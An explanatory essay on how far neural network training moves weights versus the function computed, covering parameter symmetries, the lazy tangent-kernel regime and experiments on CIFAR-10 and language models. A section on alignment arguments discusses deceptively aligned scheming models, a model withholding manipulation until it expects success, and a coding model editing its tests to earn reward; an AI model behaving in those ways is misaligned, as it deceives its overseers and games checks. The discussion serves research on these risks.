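# How far neural network training travels, measured in weights and in function

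## Weight distance and function distance

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier combines a photograph's pixel values with the network's weights through several layers of multiplication and addition, then outputs a score for each category. Different weights give the same photograph different scores. A network that recognizes handwritten digits may have a hundred thousand weights, while large language models have billions.

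Training starts from an initial set of weights (the initialization), usually chosen at random, and adjusts them by gradient descent. Each step calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the network's error on some examples, called the loss, and then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this step very many times, and researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Fine-tuning continues training from a finished model, on new data or for a new reward.

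Each training step changes the weights and, through them, the function that the network computes. A small change in the weights can radically change what the network does, while a very large one can leave its outputs exactly the same. A common claim about training does not distinguish between these two changes. It holds that because gradient descent moves in small steps, it ends only at solutions close to where it started, or close to what it found early on, but "close" could refer to the weights or to the function.

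The best-known case of a late change in function is grokking, in which accuracy on held-out examples rises long after the network has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), who named it in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on tables of arithmetic such as division modulo 97. They used half of the table for training and held back the rest. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps and barely changed for the rest of the run. Accuracy on the held-out half stayed close to the level of guessing until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step one million.

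### Measures of a change in weights

A network's weights can be written as one long list, θ, which training changes from θ₀ to θ₁. The usual measure of how far the weights move is the Euclidean distance ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each weight. "Weight distance" without further qualification means this measure.

This distance grows with the size of the network. If each of a million weights moves by 0.001, the distance is 1, although no single weight has moved far. So researchers often use a relative distance, dividing by the length of the starting vector, ‖θ₀‖. Another option is the angle between θ₀ and θ₁, which doesn't depend on changes in length. For example, doubling every weight gives a relative distance of 1 and an angle of zero.

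Two further measures describe the shape of a change rather than its size. One is the share of weights that changed at all, or by more than some threshold. It depends on the threshold and on how many digits the computer keeps for each weight. The other is rank. The weights between two layers form a matrix, so the change to them is also a matrix, and its rank is the number of independent directions needed to build it. For example, multiplying a column of 1,000 numbers by a row of 1,000 numbers produces a change that can alter every entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. If it does, the share of changed weights is 100%, but the rank is 1, and 2,000 numbers describe the whole change.

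### Measures of a change in function

The simplest function distance between two classifiers is the share of inputs on which they predict different categories. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures, lists it as disagreement. It is not the same as a difference in accuracy, because two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of inputs can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of inputs.

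Disagreement misses changes in confidence, since a category whose probability rises from 51% to 99% is the prediction both before and after. The L2 distance detects these changes. It is the square root of the average, over inputs, of the squared length of the difference between the two networks' output vectors. When the outputs are probabilities, as in classifiers and language models, a common alternative is the KL divergence, the average over inputs of Σ p·log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the two networks give to each possible output and the sum is over those outputs. The KL divergence depends on the order of the two networks. With natural logarithms, which give a result in nats, it is 0.51 when p is (0.5, 0.5) and q is (0.9, 0.1), and 0.37 when the two are swapped.

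All of these measures are averages over inputs, so they are meaningful only when the inputs are specified. In the grokking run, the checkpoints at step 10,000 and step one million agree on almost all of the training half of the table, because both get nearly everything right there. They disagree on almost all of the held-out half, where the earlier checkpoint is at chance level and the later one is right. Both results are correct function distances between the same two networks. Klabunde and colleagues warn more generally that high similarity on one set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to bring out differences.

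### A network with two weights

The gap between the two kinds of distance does not need a large network. Take one with a single input x and two weights, a and b, which computes

f(x) = a·b·x.

At (a, b) = (10, 0.1), f(x) = x. Swapping the two values to (0.1, 10) does not change the output, because the product is still 1. Raising b from 0.1 to 0.2 while a stays at 10 doubles the output. The table compares these two moves, with function distance computed over inputs whose average square is 1.

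| Measure | Swap to (0.1, 10) | Raise b, to (10, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean weight distance | 14.0 | 0.1 |
| Distance relative to the starting norm | 1.4 | 0.01 |
| Angle | 89° | 0.6° |
| Share of weights changed | 100% | 50% |
| L2 function distance | 0 | 1 |

Every weight measure in the table ranks the moves in the wrong order, so dividing by the norm or switching to angles does not help. The path between the endpoints also matters. The output is x at both (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), but halfway along the straight line between them, both weights are 5.05 and the output is about 25.5x. The function stays the same along the way only if the weights follow the curve a·b = 1.

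### Rescaling and reordering

The swap is an example of a parameter symmetry, a transformation of the weights that leaves the output the same for every input (Lim, Putterman and colleagues, 2024, *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*). Ordinary networks have many such symmetries, and two kinds matter most.

Rescaling works on one hidden unit, which holds an intermediate value between input and output. Many networks pass each hidden value z through the function max(0, z), known as ReLU. For any positive α, max(0, αz) = α·max(0, z), so multiplying all the weights into a unit by α and dividing all the weights out of it by α leaves the network's function unchanged. The swap above does this with α = 0.01. Because α has no upper limit, neither does the weight distance between two networks that compute the same function.

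Reordering the hidden units in a layer can also leave the network's output unchanged. A network with one hidden layer computes W₂σ(W₁x), where the matrix W₁ holds the incoming weights, W₂ holds the outgoing weights, and σ acts on each hidden unit separately. For any permutation matrix P, replacing W₁ with PW₁ reorders the units, and replacing W₂ with W₂Pᵀ undoes the reordering. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d free scaling factors and d! orderings for a layer of d hidden units. A layer of 128 units has more than 10²¹⁵ orderings.

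Some of the weight distance between separately trained networks comes from differences in the order of their hidden units. Lim and colleagues describe the commonly cited evidence that a network with weights halfway between those of two independently trained networks typically performs poorly, but can perform as well as either if the hidden units of one are first reordered to match the other. They also built networks in which some weights are fixed constants, so that the units cannot be reordered, and found that halfway networks then worked well without any matching. However, matching does not always succeed, and evidence in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that reordering cannot fully explain how similar trained networks are.

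In the two-weight network, gradient descent with very small steps does not move the weights along the symmetry, but weight decay does. Any loss that depends only on the function depends only on the product a·b, so its gradient is proportional to (b, a). This is at right angles to (a, −b), the direction of the curve along which the product stays constant. Weight decay is a common extra term that steadily shrinks all weights toward zero. While fitting the data keeps the product near 1, weight decay moves the weights from (10, 0.1) toward (1, 1), where the sum of squares is 2 instead of about 100. These two points are about 9 apart in weight space, but the function hardly changes along the way.

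### Why direction matters as much as length

For small changes a single formula links the two distances. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, for one input. A small weight change Δ then changes the outputs by about JΔ, and the squared length of that is ΔᵀJᵀJΔ. Averaging over the inputs gives

(function distance)² ≈ ΔᵀKΔ, where K is the average of JᵀJ.

The function distance here is the L2 distance. *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (Dhawan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar formula for the KL divergence, with a factor of one half and the Fisher information matrix in place of K.

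K converts distance in weights to distance in outputs at a rate that depends on the direction of the step, so steps of the same length can change the function by very different amounts. At (10, 0.1) in the two-weight network, the output is a hundred times as sensitive to b as to a. A step of length 1 in b, to (10, 1.1), changes the output from x to 11x, a function distance of 10. A step of almost the same length, to (11, 0.09), changes the output from x to 0.99x, a function distance of 0.01, which is a thousand times smaller.

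Large networks have many directions of the second sort. N inputs with C outputs each give only N·C output values, so if the network has more weights than that, there must be directions in which a small step changes none of those values. These directions depend on the inputs, because K is an average over them.

The formula is local and can fail badly over longer distances. For the swap from (10, 0.1) to (0.1, 10), it predicts a function distance of 98, but the true distance is zero. It can also underestimate the distance, when a direction that has little effect on the function near the starting weights has a larger effect further out. Dhawan and colleagues used approximations of this kind to stop a network from losing an old task while it learned a new one, and in several examples even the exact version of the quadratic formula performed poorly. In a special case called the lazy regime, a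 network behaves like its linear approximation at the starting weights throughout training, but one cannot assume that a given network is in this regime.

Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, measured how far the harmless directions reach in small ReLU networks trained on images of handwritten digits. They looked for weight changes that leave the outputs nearly fixed on a given dataset. This is a weaker requirement than symmetry, so many more changes meet it. For instance, if a ReLU unit is off for some images, its incoming weights can change without affecting the outputs on those images, as long as the unit stays off. In a network with 64 units per hidden layer, they could typically move the weights about 300 times as far along the directions they had constructed as along generic ones before the outputs shifted noticeably.

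This freedom mostly doesn't depend on the choice of images. In a wider network, adding 10,000 new images to the original 10,000 left between 94% and 99% of the harmless directions in the hidden layers still harmless. The factor of 300 comes from small networks on an easy task and isn't universal, but it gives an idea of how little weight distance alone determines the change in function.

### An early direct comparison

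Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, were among the first to compare the two distances over the course of training. They trained an image classifier from three random initializations on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. After each epoch (one pass through the data), they saved the weights and the network's outputs on one large batch of validation images. They then computed the distance between every pair of checkpoints, once in weights and once in L2 function distance, and plotted each set of distances as a two-dimensional map.

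The three runs start far apart in the map of weights and move further apart during training. In the map of functions, they start at almost the same point, follow nearly the same path for a while, and separate only late in training. All three end with a perfect fit to the training images and about 50% accuracy on test images. The shared start is not very surprising, since an untrained classifier tends to give all ten categories roughly equal probability whatever its random weights. The shared path is more interesting, though the evidence for it is three runs and a two-dimensional drawing.

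They also tracked the ratio of function distance to weight distance during a run on CIFAR-10. The ratio started high, then fell, and settled near epoch 60, at about the time test error stopped improving. After that, the network kept moving in both weights and function from one epoch to the next. For most of training, epochs with larger moves in weights had smaller moves in function. The exact trends depended on weight decay and other details of the set-up, but the ratio changed during training in every variant they tried.

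A few hundred images were generally enough to estimate a function distance to within a few percent. The estimate applies only to images from the same source, so the source still needs to be stated.

Benjamin and colleagues started from a version of the nearby-solutions claim. They reasoned that gradient descent prevents large jumps in weights, and that if this locality is part of why trained networks do well on new data, directly penalizing jumps in function should help further. On CIFAR-10, the penalty helped early in training but gave no final advantage at the same learning rate (the size of each step). On a task with digits fed in one pixel at a time, it beat plain gradient descent but not Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent. They took the gain on the digit task as a sign that ordinary training moves less locally in function than in weights.

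Mao, Griniasty and colleagues also found a shared path in a much larger experiment, reported in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023). They collected about 150,000 checkpoints from 2,296 training configurations on CIFAR-10, with different architectures, sizes, optimizers and initializations. Weight distance is undefined between most of these networks because they have different numbers of weights, but function distance can still be measured. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in the distances between the networks' predictions. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the shared path. But these predictions were on the training images, where nearly all the networks were approaching the same correct answers. On test images, the typical error ranged from about 10% for the best architecture to 40% for the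 worst, so the networks cannot all have ended at the same function there.

Networks that are far apart in weights sometimes also differ in function. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) compares a run of plain stochastic gradient descent with one that adds momentum, a running average of past steps. The distance between the two runs in weights was of the same order as their distance from the initialization, and their outputs on 10,000 held-out images also diverged. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network early in training, changed as little as one weight in one of them, and trained both on the same data in the same order. The copies ended up apart in weights, and the loss rose along the straight line between them. The size of that rise was closely related to weight distance in some settings but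 not in others.

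## What it can mean that training finds only nearby solutions

The claim that training finds only nearby solutions can be read in at least four ways. The readings differ in what is supposed to be close, so testing them requires different measurements, and a result can refute one without refuting the others.

| Reading | What it holds | What to measure | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight reading | The final weights lie close to the initialization | Weight distance, against a stated yardstick | Final weights far from the initialization by that yardstick |
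| Linear reading | The final network is close to its linear approximation at the initialization | Function distance between the network and that approximation | A large gap between the two |
| Output reading | Outputs stay close to those of the initialization, or of an early checkpoint | Function distance on stated inputs | Very different outputs on those inputs |
| Path reading | Training reaches only what a path of small, locally favored steps leads to | Neither distance, only whether such a path exists | A run that reaches a solution with no such path to it |

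The weight, linear and output readings can disagree even in the two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x, starting at (a, b) = (10, 0.1). Raising b to 0.2 doubles the output, so the new solution is not nearby under the output reading. It is nearby under the weight reading, because b changes by only 0.1, and under the linear reading, because the output is linear in b while a stays fixed. Swapping the starting weights gives a solution that is nearby only under the output reading, because the output stays the same but the weights move far and the linear approximation is badly wrong.

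### Which weights count as close

The distance that weights travel in training is usually compared with the length of the starting weight vector. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, also compare it with the distance to the closest solution. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, then every solution with zero loss lies at least √(2ℓ/L) from the initialization, where ℓ is the starting loss. Under further assumptions about the slope of the loss, they prove that gradient descent finds a solution within a neighborhood whose size is optimal up to a factor of two. So a solution can be far from the initialization relative to the starting norm and still be about as near as the closest solution.

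In language-model pretraining, the weights do move far by the usual measure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, trained 124-million-weight models with six optimizers, from the same initialization and on the same data. After 5,000 steps, both the weights and the hidden states (the intermediate values inside the network) had moved substantially from where they started. This is also evidence against the linear reading, because neither should move much in the lazy regime.

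The six optimizers also led to increasingly different weights. But the losses of the models trained with two of them, Adam and Muon, stayed about 0.07 apart across batches of held-out text, so these models largely agreed on which text was hard. This agreement is a weaker result than a small function distance, because the loss depends only on the probability a model gives to the token that came next.

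The claim that training finds only solutions with nearby weights can also fail when distance is measured from an early checkpoint. *Stuck in a What?* (2016) describes a network that reached a training error of about 1% after 10 epochs. Copies of it, trained further on the same data in different orders, ended with weights that were far apart. The paper also reports that the weights kept moving after every model had reached zero error.

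### The tangent-space debate

Alignment researchers took up the linear reading in 2021 while discussing the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin had proposed in 2018. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a later review, summarizes the hypothesis as saying that much of what matters in training happens at initialization. In a popular version, a random network already contains a subnetwork that does the task fairly well, and training strengthens it.

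The forum writer johnswentworth doubted this version in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021), arguing that networks are too small to contain a ready-made dog detector by chance. The post replaces subnetworks with the tangent space at initialization, the set of all functions that a linear approximation around the starting weights can produce as the weights vary. In this picture, the random starting weights determine the candidate functions, and training picks one that fits the data. The post bases this on findings that the weights of large networks change very little during training.

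One commenter asked whether this meant that the successive gradient steps "even out" to a single update. The reply was that they amount to a single Newton step. A Newton step jumps straight to the solution of the linearized equations, which gradient descent approaches over many steps. Another commenter proposed finding the lowest-loss point in the tangent space directly and testing whether it performs as well as the result of ordinary training. For squared error, finding that point means solving one large linear system.

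*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* raised the main objection to the linear model (NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, and GP is a related model). In ordinary training, intermediate neurons come to represent things like curves, elements of grammar or cats, and fine-tuning often reuses them. The post argues that the linear model cannot account for this. Commenters accepted the mathematical result for infinitely wide networks, but at least one remained very skeptical that it shows an inability to learn features. Zhang and colleagues found that hidden states move, which supports the objection, at least for language-model pretraining.

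The debate matters for alignment because some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis seem to imply that a random network already contains deceptive agents, a worry Demski raised in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. The tangent-space version of this worry depends on the linear reading, since otherwise the initialization doesn't determine the candidate functions. Even on that reading, a function in the tangent space is only one that changing the weights could produce, not one that the untrained network already computes.

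### Small steps can add up to long distances

The path reading differs from the weight reading, but the two are easy to confuse because a method that takes small steps sounds like one that stays near its starting point. The path length of a training run is the sum of the lengths of all its steps, while the displacement is the straight-line distance from the first weights to the last. The displacement can't exceed the path length, but it can be far smaller.

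A million steps of length 0.001 give a path length of 1,000. The displacement is also 1,000 if all the steps point the same way, but it is typically about 1 if they point in independent random directions. This is because aligned contributions grow with the number of steps and random ones only with its square root, as LeDoux (2026) notes in *The Order Is The Message*.

The loss doesn't supply a fixed limit either. In the idealized case of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the squared speed of the weights equals the rate at which the loss falls. It follows that

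displacement ≤ path length ≤ √(T · total fall in loss),

where T is the training time, measured as the number of steps times the learning rate. This cap keeps growing for as long as training continues.

Step length also doesn't determine how far the function moves. In the two-weight network, about a hundred steps of length 0.001 are enough to double the output, while the drift toward (1, 1) under weight decay takes thousands of steps of that length and hardly changes the output.

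In real training runs, the movement of the weights ranges from nearly random to strongly directed. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) covers language models fine-tuned with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and favors those that earn more reward. The models' large weight matrices moved almost randomly, and a random-walk formula predicted the total displacement to within 4%. For transformers trained with AdamW, a standard optimizer, *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) reports that a single direction accounted for 60–80% of the total drift, even though individual gradients can vary widely.

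The distance weights move doesn't measure progress. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) compares constant and decaying learning rates late in the training of diffusion models like those used to generate images. The weights moved by about 68 to 70 every 1,000 steps with the constant rate and by less than 1 with the decaying one. According to the paper, the larger figure may reflect directed progress, random motion or both.

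On its own, the path reading rules out very little. The "small" part is nearly true by definition, because gradient descent is designed to take small steps. The "locally favored" part is weaker than it sounds, because each step uses a random batch of data and may raise the loss on the rest. The reading becomes testable only when someone names a kind of solution and argues that no favored path leads to it.

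### How alignment writers use the claim

Many alignment arguments are about whether training would reach a deceptively aligned, or scheming, model, which behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Some people argue that gradient descent is unlikely to reach such a model, and others that it would reach one before it reached an honest model.

In the report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the "nearest max-reward goal" argument. Suppose a model learns that it is in training while its goal still earns less than the maximum reward. Training will then push it toward the nearest goal that earns the maximum. So many long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme that one of them is likely to be close by.

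Carlsmith uses "nearest" as a stand-in for "the sort of modification that SGD will in fact make" rather than for distance in weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves roughly in the direction in which reward rises most steeply. Two models with almost identical weights could therefore still count as far apart if the first step from one to the other does not increase reward.

Carlsmith sees this as a relatively strong objection to the argument, because SGD can't "hop" to a goal. In an example from Evan Hubinger, a model goes from wanting gold coins in the current training episode to wanting them over all time. Described in words, the change only deletes a time limit, but gradient descent would make it only if a slightly longer horizon already earned slightly more reward, or if some other gradual route existed, which Carlsmith does not rule out. Honest goals may also be close, since earlier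 training has already pushed the model toward them.

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that deception is the default outcome. Xu (2020), in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, compares how much each step toward a type of model improves performance and how many steps it takes to get there. Once a model's goal agrees with the training goal in 99% of cases, correcting the rest improves performance only slightly, while learning more about the world, including the training process, continues to improve it. In Xu's numerical illustration, the model becomes able to deceive at step 125, long before it is aligned, but Xu assumed the growth curves that produce this number. The argument depends on the order of events along a path, so neither weight distance nor function distance could settle it.

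Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* uses the path reading to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that deception needs both long-term goals and an awareness of being in training, and that a little of one is useless without the other, so the gradient should favor neither. This holds if both are useless below some threshold. But if the benefit behaves like the product a·b, where a and b are the amounts of each trait, the gradient vanishes only when both are exactly zero, and a trace of one is enough to favor the other. Xu also expects awareness to develop anyway, as a by-product of learning to predict text.

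A related forum argument assumes that capabilities vary continuously with the weights. A skilled manipulator must then develop from a clumsy one, so training that punishes clumsy manipulation would prevent skilled manipulation from developing. One reply is that a continuous change can still be very steep. Another is that a model could hold back until it expected to succeed, leaving no clumsy attempts to punish.

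Ruthenis (2022) argues in *Greed Is the Root of This Evil* that gradient descent causes trouble because it takes the steepest path rather than the shortest. It rewards whatever helps immediately, so crude shortcuts accumulate before the model can represent the intended goal, and then leave little pressure to adopt it. One commenter proposed a variant of gradient descent designed to stay close to its starting point. Someone replied, doubting that this would "meaningfully change the fundamental dynamics". If that is right, keeping the weights close to where they started would not solve the problem Ruthenis describes.

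Other writers think gradient descent can reach distant, better regions of the loss landscape almost regardless of its route. If so, a model's early goals, good or bad, might not survive. These writers cite interpretations of grokking in which the general solution builds up gradually from the start, while memorized answers still dominate the output. Their view contradicts the weight reading, and the output reading relative to an early checkpoint, but a gradual build-up still proceeds by small favored steps. Their main disagreement with Xu and Ruthenis is over whether what training finds early constrains where it ends.

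### What a worry about loopholes requires

A loophole in a training objective is a way to earn reward without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests might edit the tests. If the model didn't do this before training, the claim that training finds only nearby solutions is reassuring only if it implies that the model still won't do it afterwards. This is the output reading of the claim, applied to tasks where the model could edit the tests.

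On those tasks, a small function distance guarantees that the probability of any behavior has changed little. By Pinsker's inequality, the change is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence in nats between the old and new distributions over complete answers. A divergence of 0.02 therefore limits the change to 10 percentage points.

A limit on the average divergence over all tasks guarantees much less. If one task in a thousand has the loophole, an average divergence of 0.001 allows a divergence of 1 on each of those tasks, which is enough to raise the probability of cheating from 37% to 100%.

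A model that stays close to its starting point also keeps its original faults. According to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the main danger of shaping an AI's desires too much is that it will exploit loopholes, and one of the main dangers of shaping them too little is path dependence.

The weight reading is reassuring only if there is also a limit on how much the outputs can change per unit of weight distance. That limit would have to hold on the tasks with the loophole, and all the way from the old weights to the new ones.

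Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured how much this rate varies between stages of language-model training. The measure, leverage, is the KL divergence that a weight change causes divided by the divergence from a random change of the same length, using an approximation for small changes. Two long stretches of pretraining moved the weights by more than a third of their norm and had leverages of 0.78 and 0.95, about the same as random changes. Stages of preference training, which teaches a model to favor better answers over worse ones, moved the weights by a thousandth of their norm or less but had leverages of 378 to 22,570. Because the divergence grows with the square of the length, such an update changes the outputs as much as a random one about 20 to 150 times as long.

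A limit based on typical directions would therefore badly underestimate what fine-tuning can do. Shiromani's figures are also averages over ordinary web, chat, math and code text, so the rate could be quite different on tasks where the model can edit its own tests.

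## Networks that fit their data while the weights barely move

In the lazy regime, a very wide network can go from random outputs to a perfect fit of its training data while its weights move by a tiny fraction of their starting length. Both the weight reading and the linear reading of the nearby-solutions claim are true there, even though the outputs can change as much as needed to fit the data.

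### The linear approximation and the tangent kernel

Close to the starting weights θ₀, a smooth network with one output is nearly equal to its linear approximation,

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f(x; θ₀) lists the derivative of the output with respect to each weight, for input x. The approximation is linear in the weights but usually not in x, because the derivatives can depend on x in complicated ways. They act as fixed features of the input, which training can only multiply by coefficients and add up.

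Every network follows its linear approximation at the very start of training. In the lazy regime, it keeps doing so until training stops.

Suppose gradient descent takes one small step, with learning rate η, to reduce the squared error on a training input x′ where the output is too high by e. Each weight moves in proportion to its derivative at x′, so the output on another input x changes by about −η·e·k(x, x′), where

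k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ).

This k is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when changing the same weights moves both outputs in the same direction, and zero when a small training step on one input doesn't change the output for the other.

In an ordinary network, the derivatives change as the weights move, so the kernel changes too. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, the kernel of a fully connected network doesn't depend on the random starting weights and stays constant throughout training.

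### Why wide networks need only small moves

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units,

f(x) = (1/√m)·Σ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x),

with starting weights of about size 1. The factor 1/√m keeps the starting output at about size 1, because the random terms mostly cancel. Changing a single aⱼ by 0.01 hardly affects the output. But gradient descent moves all the weights in directions that help, so their effects add up instead of canceling. With 10,000 units, 10,000 changes of 0.01 each contribute about 0.0001 to the output, which makes a total change of 1. Each weight has moved by only about 1% of its size.

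In this example, the weights move a Euclidean distance of about 1 at any width, while the length of the starting vector grows as √m, so only the relative distance falls. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) measured the relative change in networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 images of digits for about 131,000 steps. With width n, the change fell as 1/√n in the input and output layers, where the number of weights is proportional to n, and as 1/n in the layers between, which have n² weights each.

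*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that proofs of lazy training assume the kernel is stable, deduce that the weights move little, and then use the small movement and the width to justify the stability. The argument is valid, despite looking circular, because it rules out any first moment at which the kernel could stop being stable.

### The laziness criterion

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that the underlying cause is the scale of the output rather than width as such. If one multiplies a model's output by a large factor α, the weights have to move less for the same change in output. For squared error, their criterion for lazy training is that

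κ = ‖h(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here h(w₀) is the output at the starting weights, y* is the target, Dh is the slope (how fast the output changes as the weights move) and D²h is the curvature (how fast the slope changes).

In the formula for κ, the distance to the target divided by the slope is roughly how far the weights have to move. Multiplying this by the curvature gives the change in slope along the way, and dividing by the slope again makes it a relative change. So κ estimates the fraction by which the slope changes before the model reaches its target. If that fraction is small, the linear approximation stays accurate all the way. A small κ is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary.

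A model with a single weight makes this concrete. Let

f(w) = α(w² − 1),

starting at w = 1, where the output is 0, with a target output of 1. The slope at the start is 2α and the curvature is 2α, so κ = 2α/(2α)² = 1/(2α). The model reaches its target at w = √(1 + 1/α).

| | α = 1 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Final weight | 1.414 | 1.005 |
| Weight distance | 0.414 | 0.005 |
| Slope at start and end | 2 and 2.83 | 200 and 201 |
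| Change in slope | 41% | 0.5% |
| True output where the linear approximation gives 1 | 1.25 | 1.0025 |

The output changes by 1 in both cases, but the weight moves about 83 times less with the larger scale. Using the linear approximation, 2α(w − 1), to choose the weight overshoots the target by 25% with the smaller scale and by 0.25% with the larger one.

The "−1" in the formula makes the starting output zero. Without it, the model 100w² would start at an output of 100, and κ would be about 0.5. To reach an output of 1, the weight would have to fall from 1 to 0.1, and the slope would fall by 90%. A large scale therefore makes training lazy only if the starting output isn't also large. In some experiments, Chizat and colleagues made the starting output zero by subtracting it from the model. They proved that, for a model whose output starts at zero and which trains for a fixed time, the weight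 movement and the gap between the model's outputs and those of its linear approximation both shrink at least as fast as 1/α.

Width matters because the network's scale is usually chosen to depend on it. For one hidden layer of m units with a factor s in front of the sum, Chizat and colleagues bound the average κ by roughly 1/√m + 1/(m·s). With s = 1/√m, as in the example above, both terms vanish as m grows. With s = 1/m, the second term stays at 1, and even an infinitely wide network can keep changing its features. Li, Luo and Zhou (2024), in *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint*, extended the result to deeper fully connected networks. They proved that training is lazy if the initial output scale grows as any positive power of the width, whereas the usual tangent-kernel theory assumes the square root of the width.

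### What a lazy network cannot learn

Each gradient step moves the weights along the derivatives at the training inputs. If those derivatives stay fixed, the trained network must have the form

f(x) = f(x; θ₀) + Σ cᵢ·k(x, xᵢ),

where the sum is over the training inputs xᵢ and training determines only the coefficients cᵢ. These can be as large as the data require. For inputs of equal length and any nonlinearity that is not a polynomial (and has no infinitely steep parts), Jacot and colleagues proved that the infinite-width kernel is positive definite. It follows that some choice of coefficients fits any labels on distinct training inputs, even random ones.

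The lazy regime doesn't limit function distance over the training inputs, but it does limit what the network can do on other inputs, because initialization fixes the shape of every k(x, xᵢ).

For example, take a network with one hidden unit,

f(x) = a·max(0, x − c),

starting at a = 1 and c = 0. Its output is zero for negative x and rises in a straight line from there. The derivative with respect to a is max(0, x), and the derivative with respect to c is −1 for positive x and 0 for negative x. Any combination of these features is still zero for negative x and a straight line for positive x. The line can be as steep as one likes, but the break stays at x = 0. Ordinary training can move the break to x = 2 simply by moving c. A wide lazy network has many breaks in random places, so this matters little for a curve in one dimension. With many input dimensions, Chizat and colleagues warn, the number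 of units needed may become unreasonably large.

This is a real limit on what training can find, and it supports the linear reading of the nearby-solutions claim. But the limit comes from the linear approximation, not from a small function distance. A small weight distance doesn't imply it either, unless something like the criterion above shows that the features stayed fixed.

Chizat and colleagues proved that, in the lazy limit, a model with too few weights to fit all its data settles at a local minimum, and that better solutions may exist farther from its starting weights. They trained a network of 50 hidden units on a continuing stream of 100-dimensional examples. With large starting weights, which make this network lazy, it ended with a high loss. The same architecture reached a low loss with small starting weights, so better solutions did exist.

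Theorists, like the commenters in the tangent-space debate, disagree about whether a lazy network learns features. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say a network learns features only if its hidden activations for a given input change, and in the infinite-width lazy limit they don't. Jacot and colleagues had pointed out that although each activation changes less as width grows, the collective change remains significant. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) goes further and defines features that do evolve in this regime. The dispute seems to be mostly about the word "features", since the kernel and the set of functions that training can reach stay fixed in this limit under either definition.

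### Early experiments on lazy and ordinary training

Chizat and colleagues first compared the two kinds of training on a problem with a known answer. A "teacher" network with three hidden units supplied the target outputs, and a larger "student" network learned to match them. In two dimensions, when the student started with small weights, its units moved toward the teacher's three directions. When it started with large weights, it also reached almost zero training loss, but its units hardly moved. In 100 dimensions, with 1,000 training examples and 50 hidden units, the error on new inputs grew with the starting scale until it leveled off at exactly the error of the linear approximation. Students with large starting weights did worse even when training was stopped at their lowest error on new inputs.

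They then trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, to classify CIFAR-10 images, using output scales from 1 to 10 million. Accuracy dropped significantly as the scale grew and then leveled off. To give the lazy networks a better chance, they also made VGG-11 eight times wider and ResNet-18, a newer design, seven times wider. In the lazy runs of these wide networks, they checked that essentially every hidden unit was on for the same images after training as before.

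| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-18, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Random features, a linear method | not given | 84.2% |
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18, ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |

Fixed features are probably not the only reason for the large gap on test images. The lazy networks also failed to fit their training images, although they had more than enough weights to do so. Chizat and colleagues traced this failure to the kernel of VGG-11, under which the network learns a few patterns in its outputs much faster than the rest. They also cite a linearized network with a specially designed architecture that avoided the problem and reached 77.4%, which is well above 62% but still below ordinary training and even below random features. The teacher–student experiment is better evidence about the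 features themselves, at least in two dimensions, where both students fitted their data.

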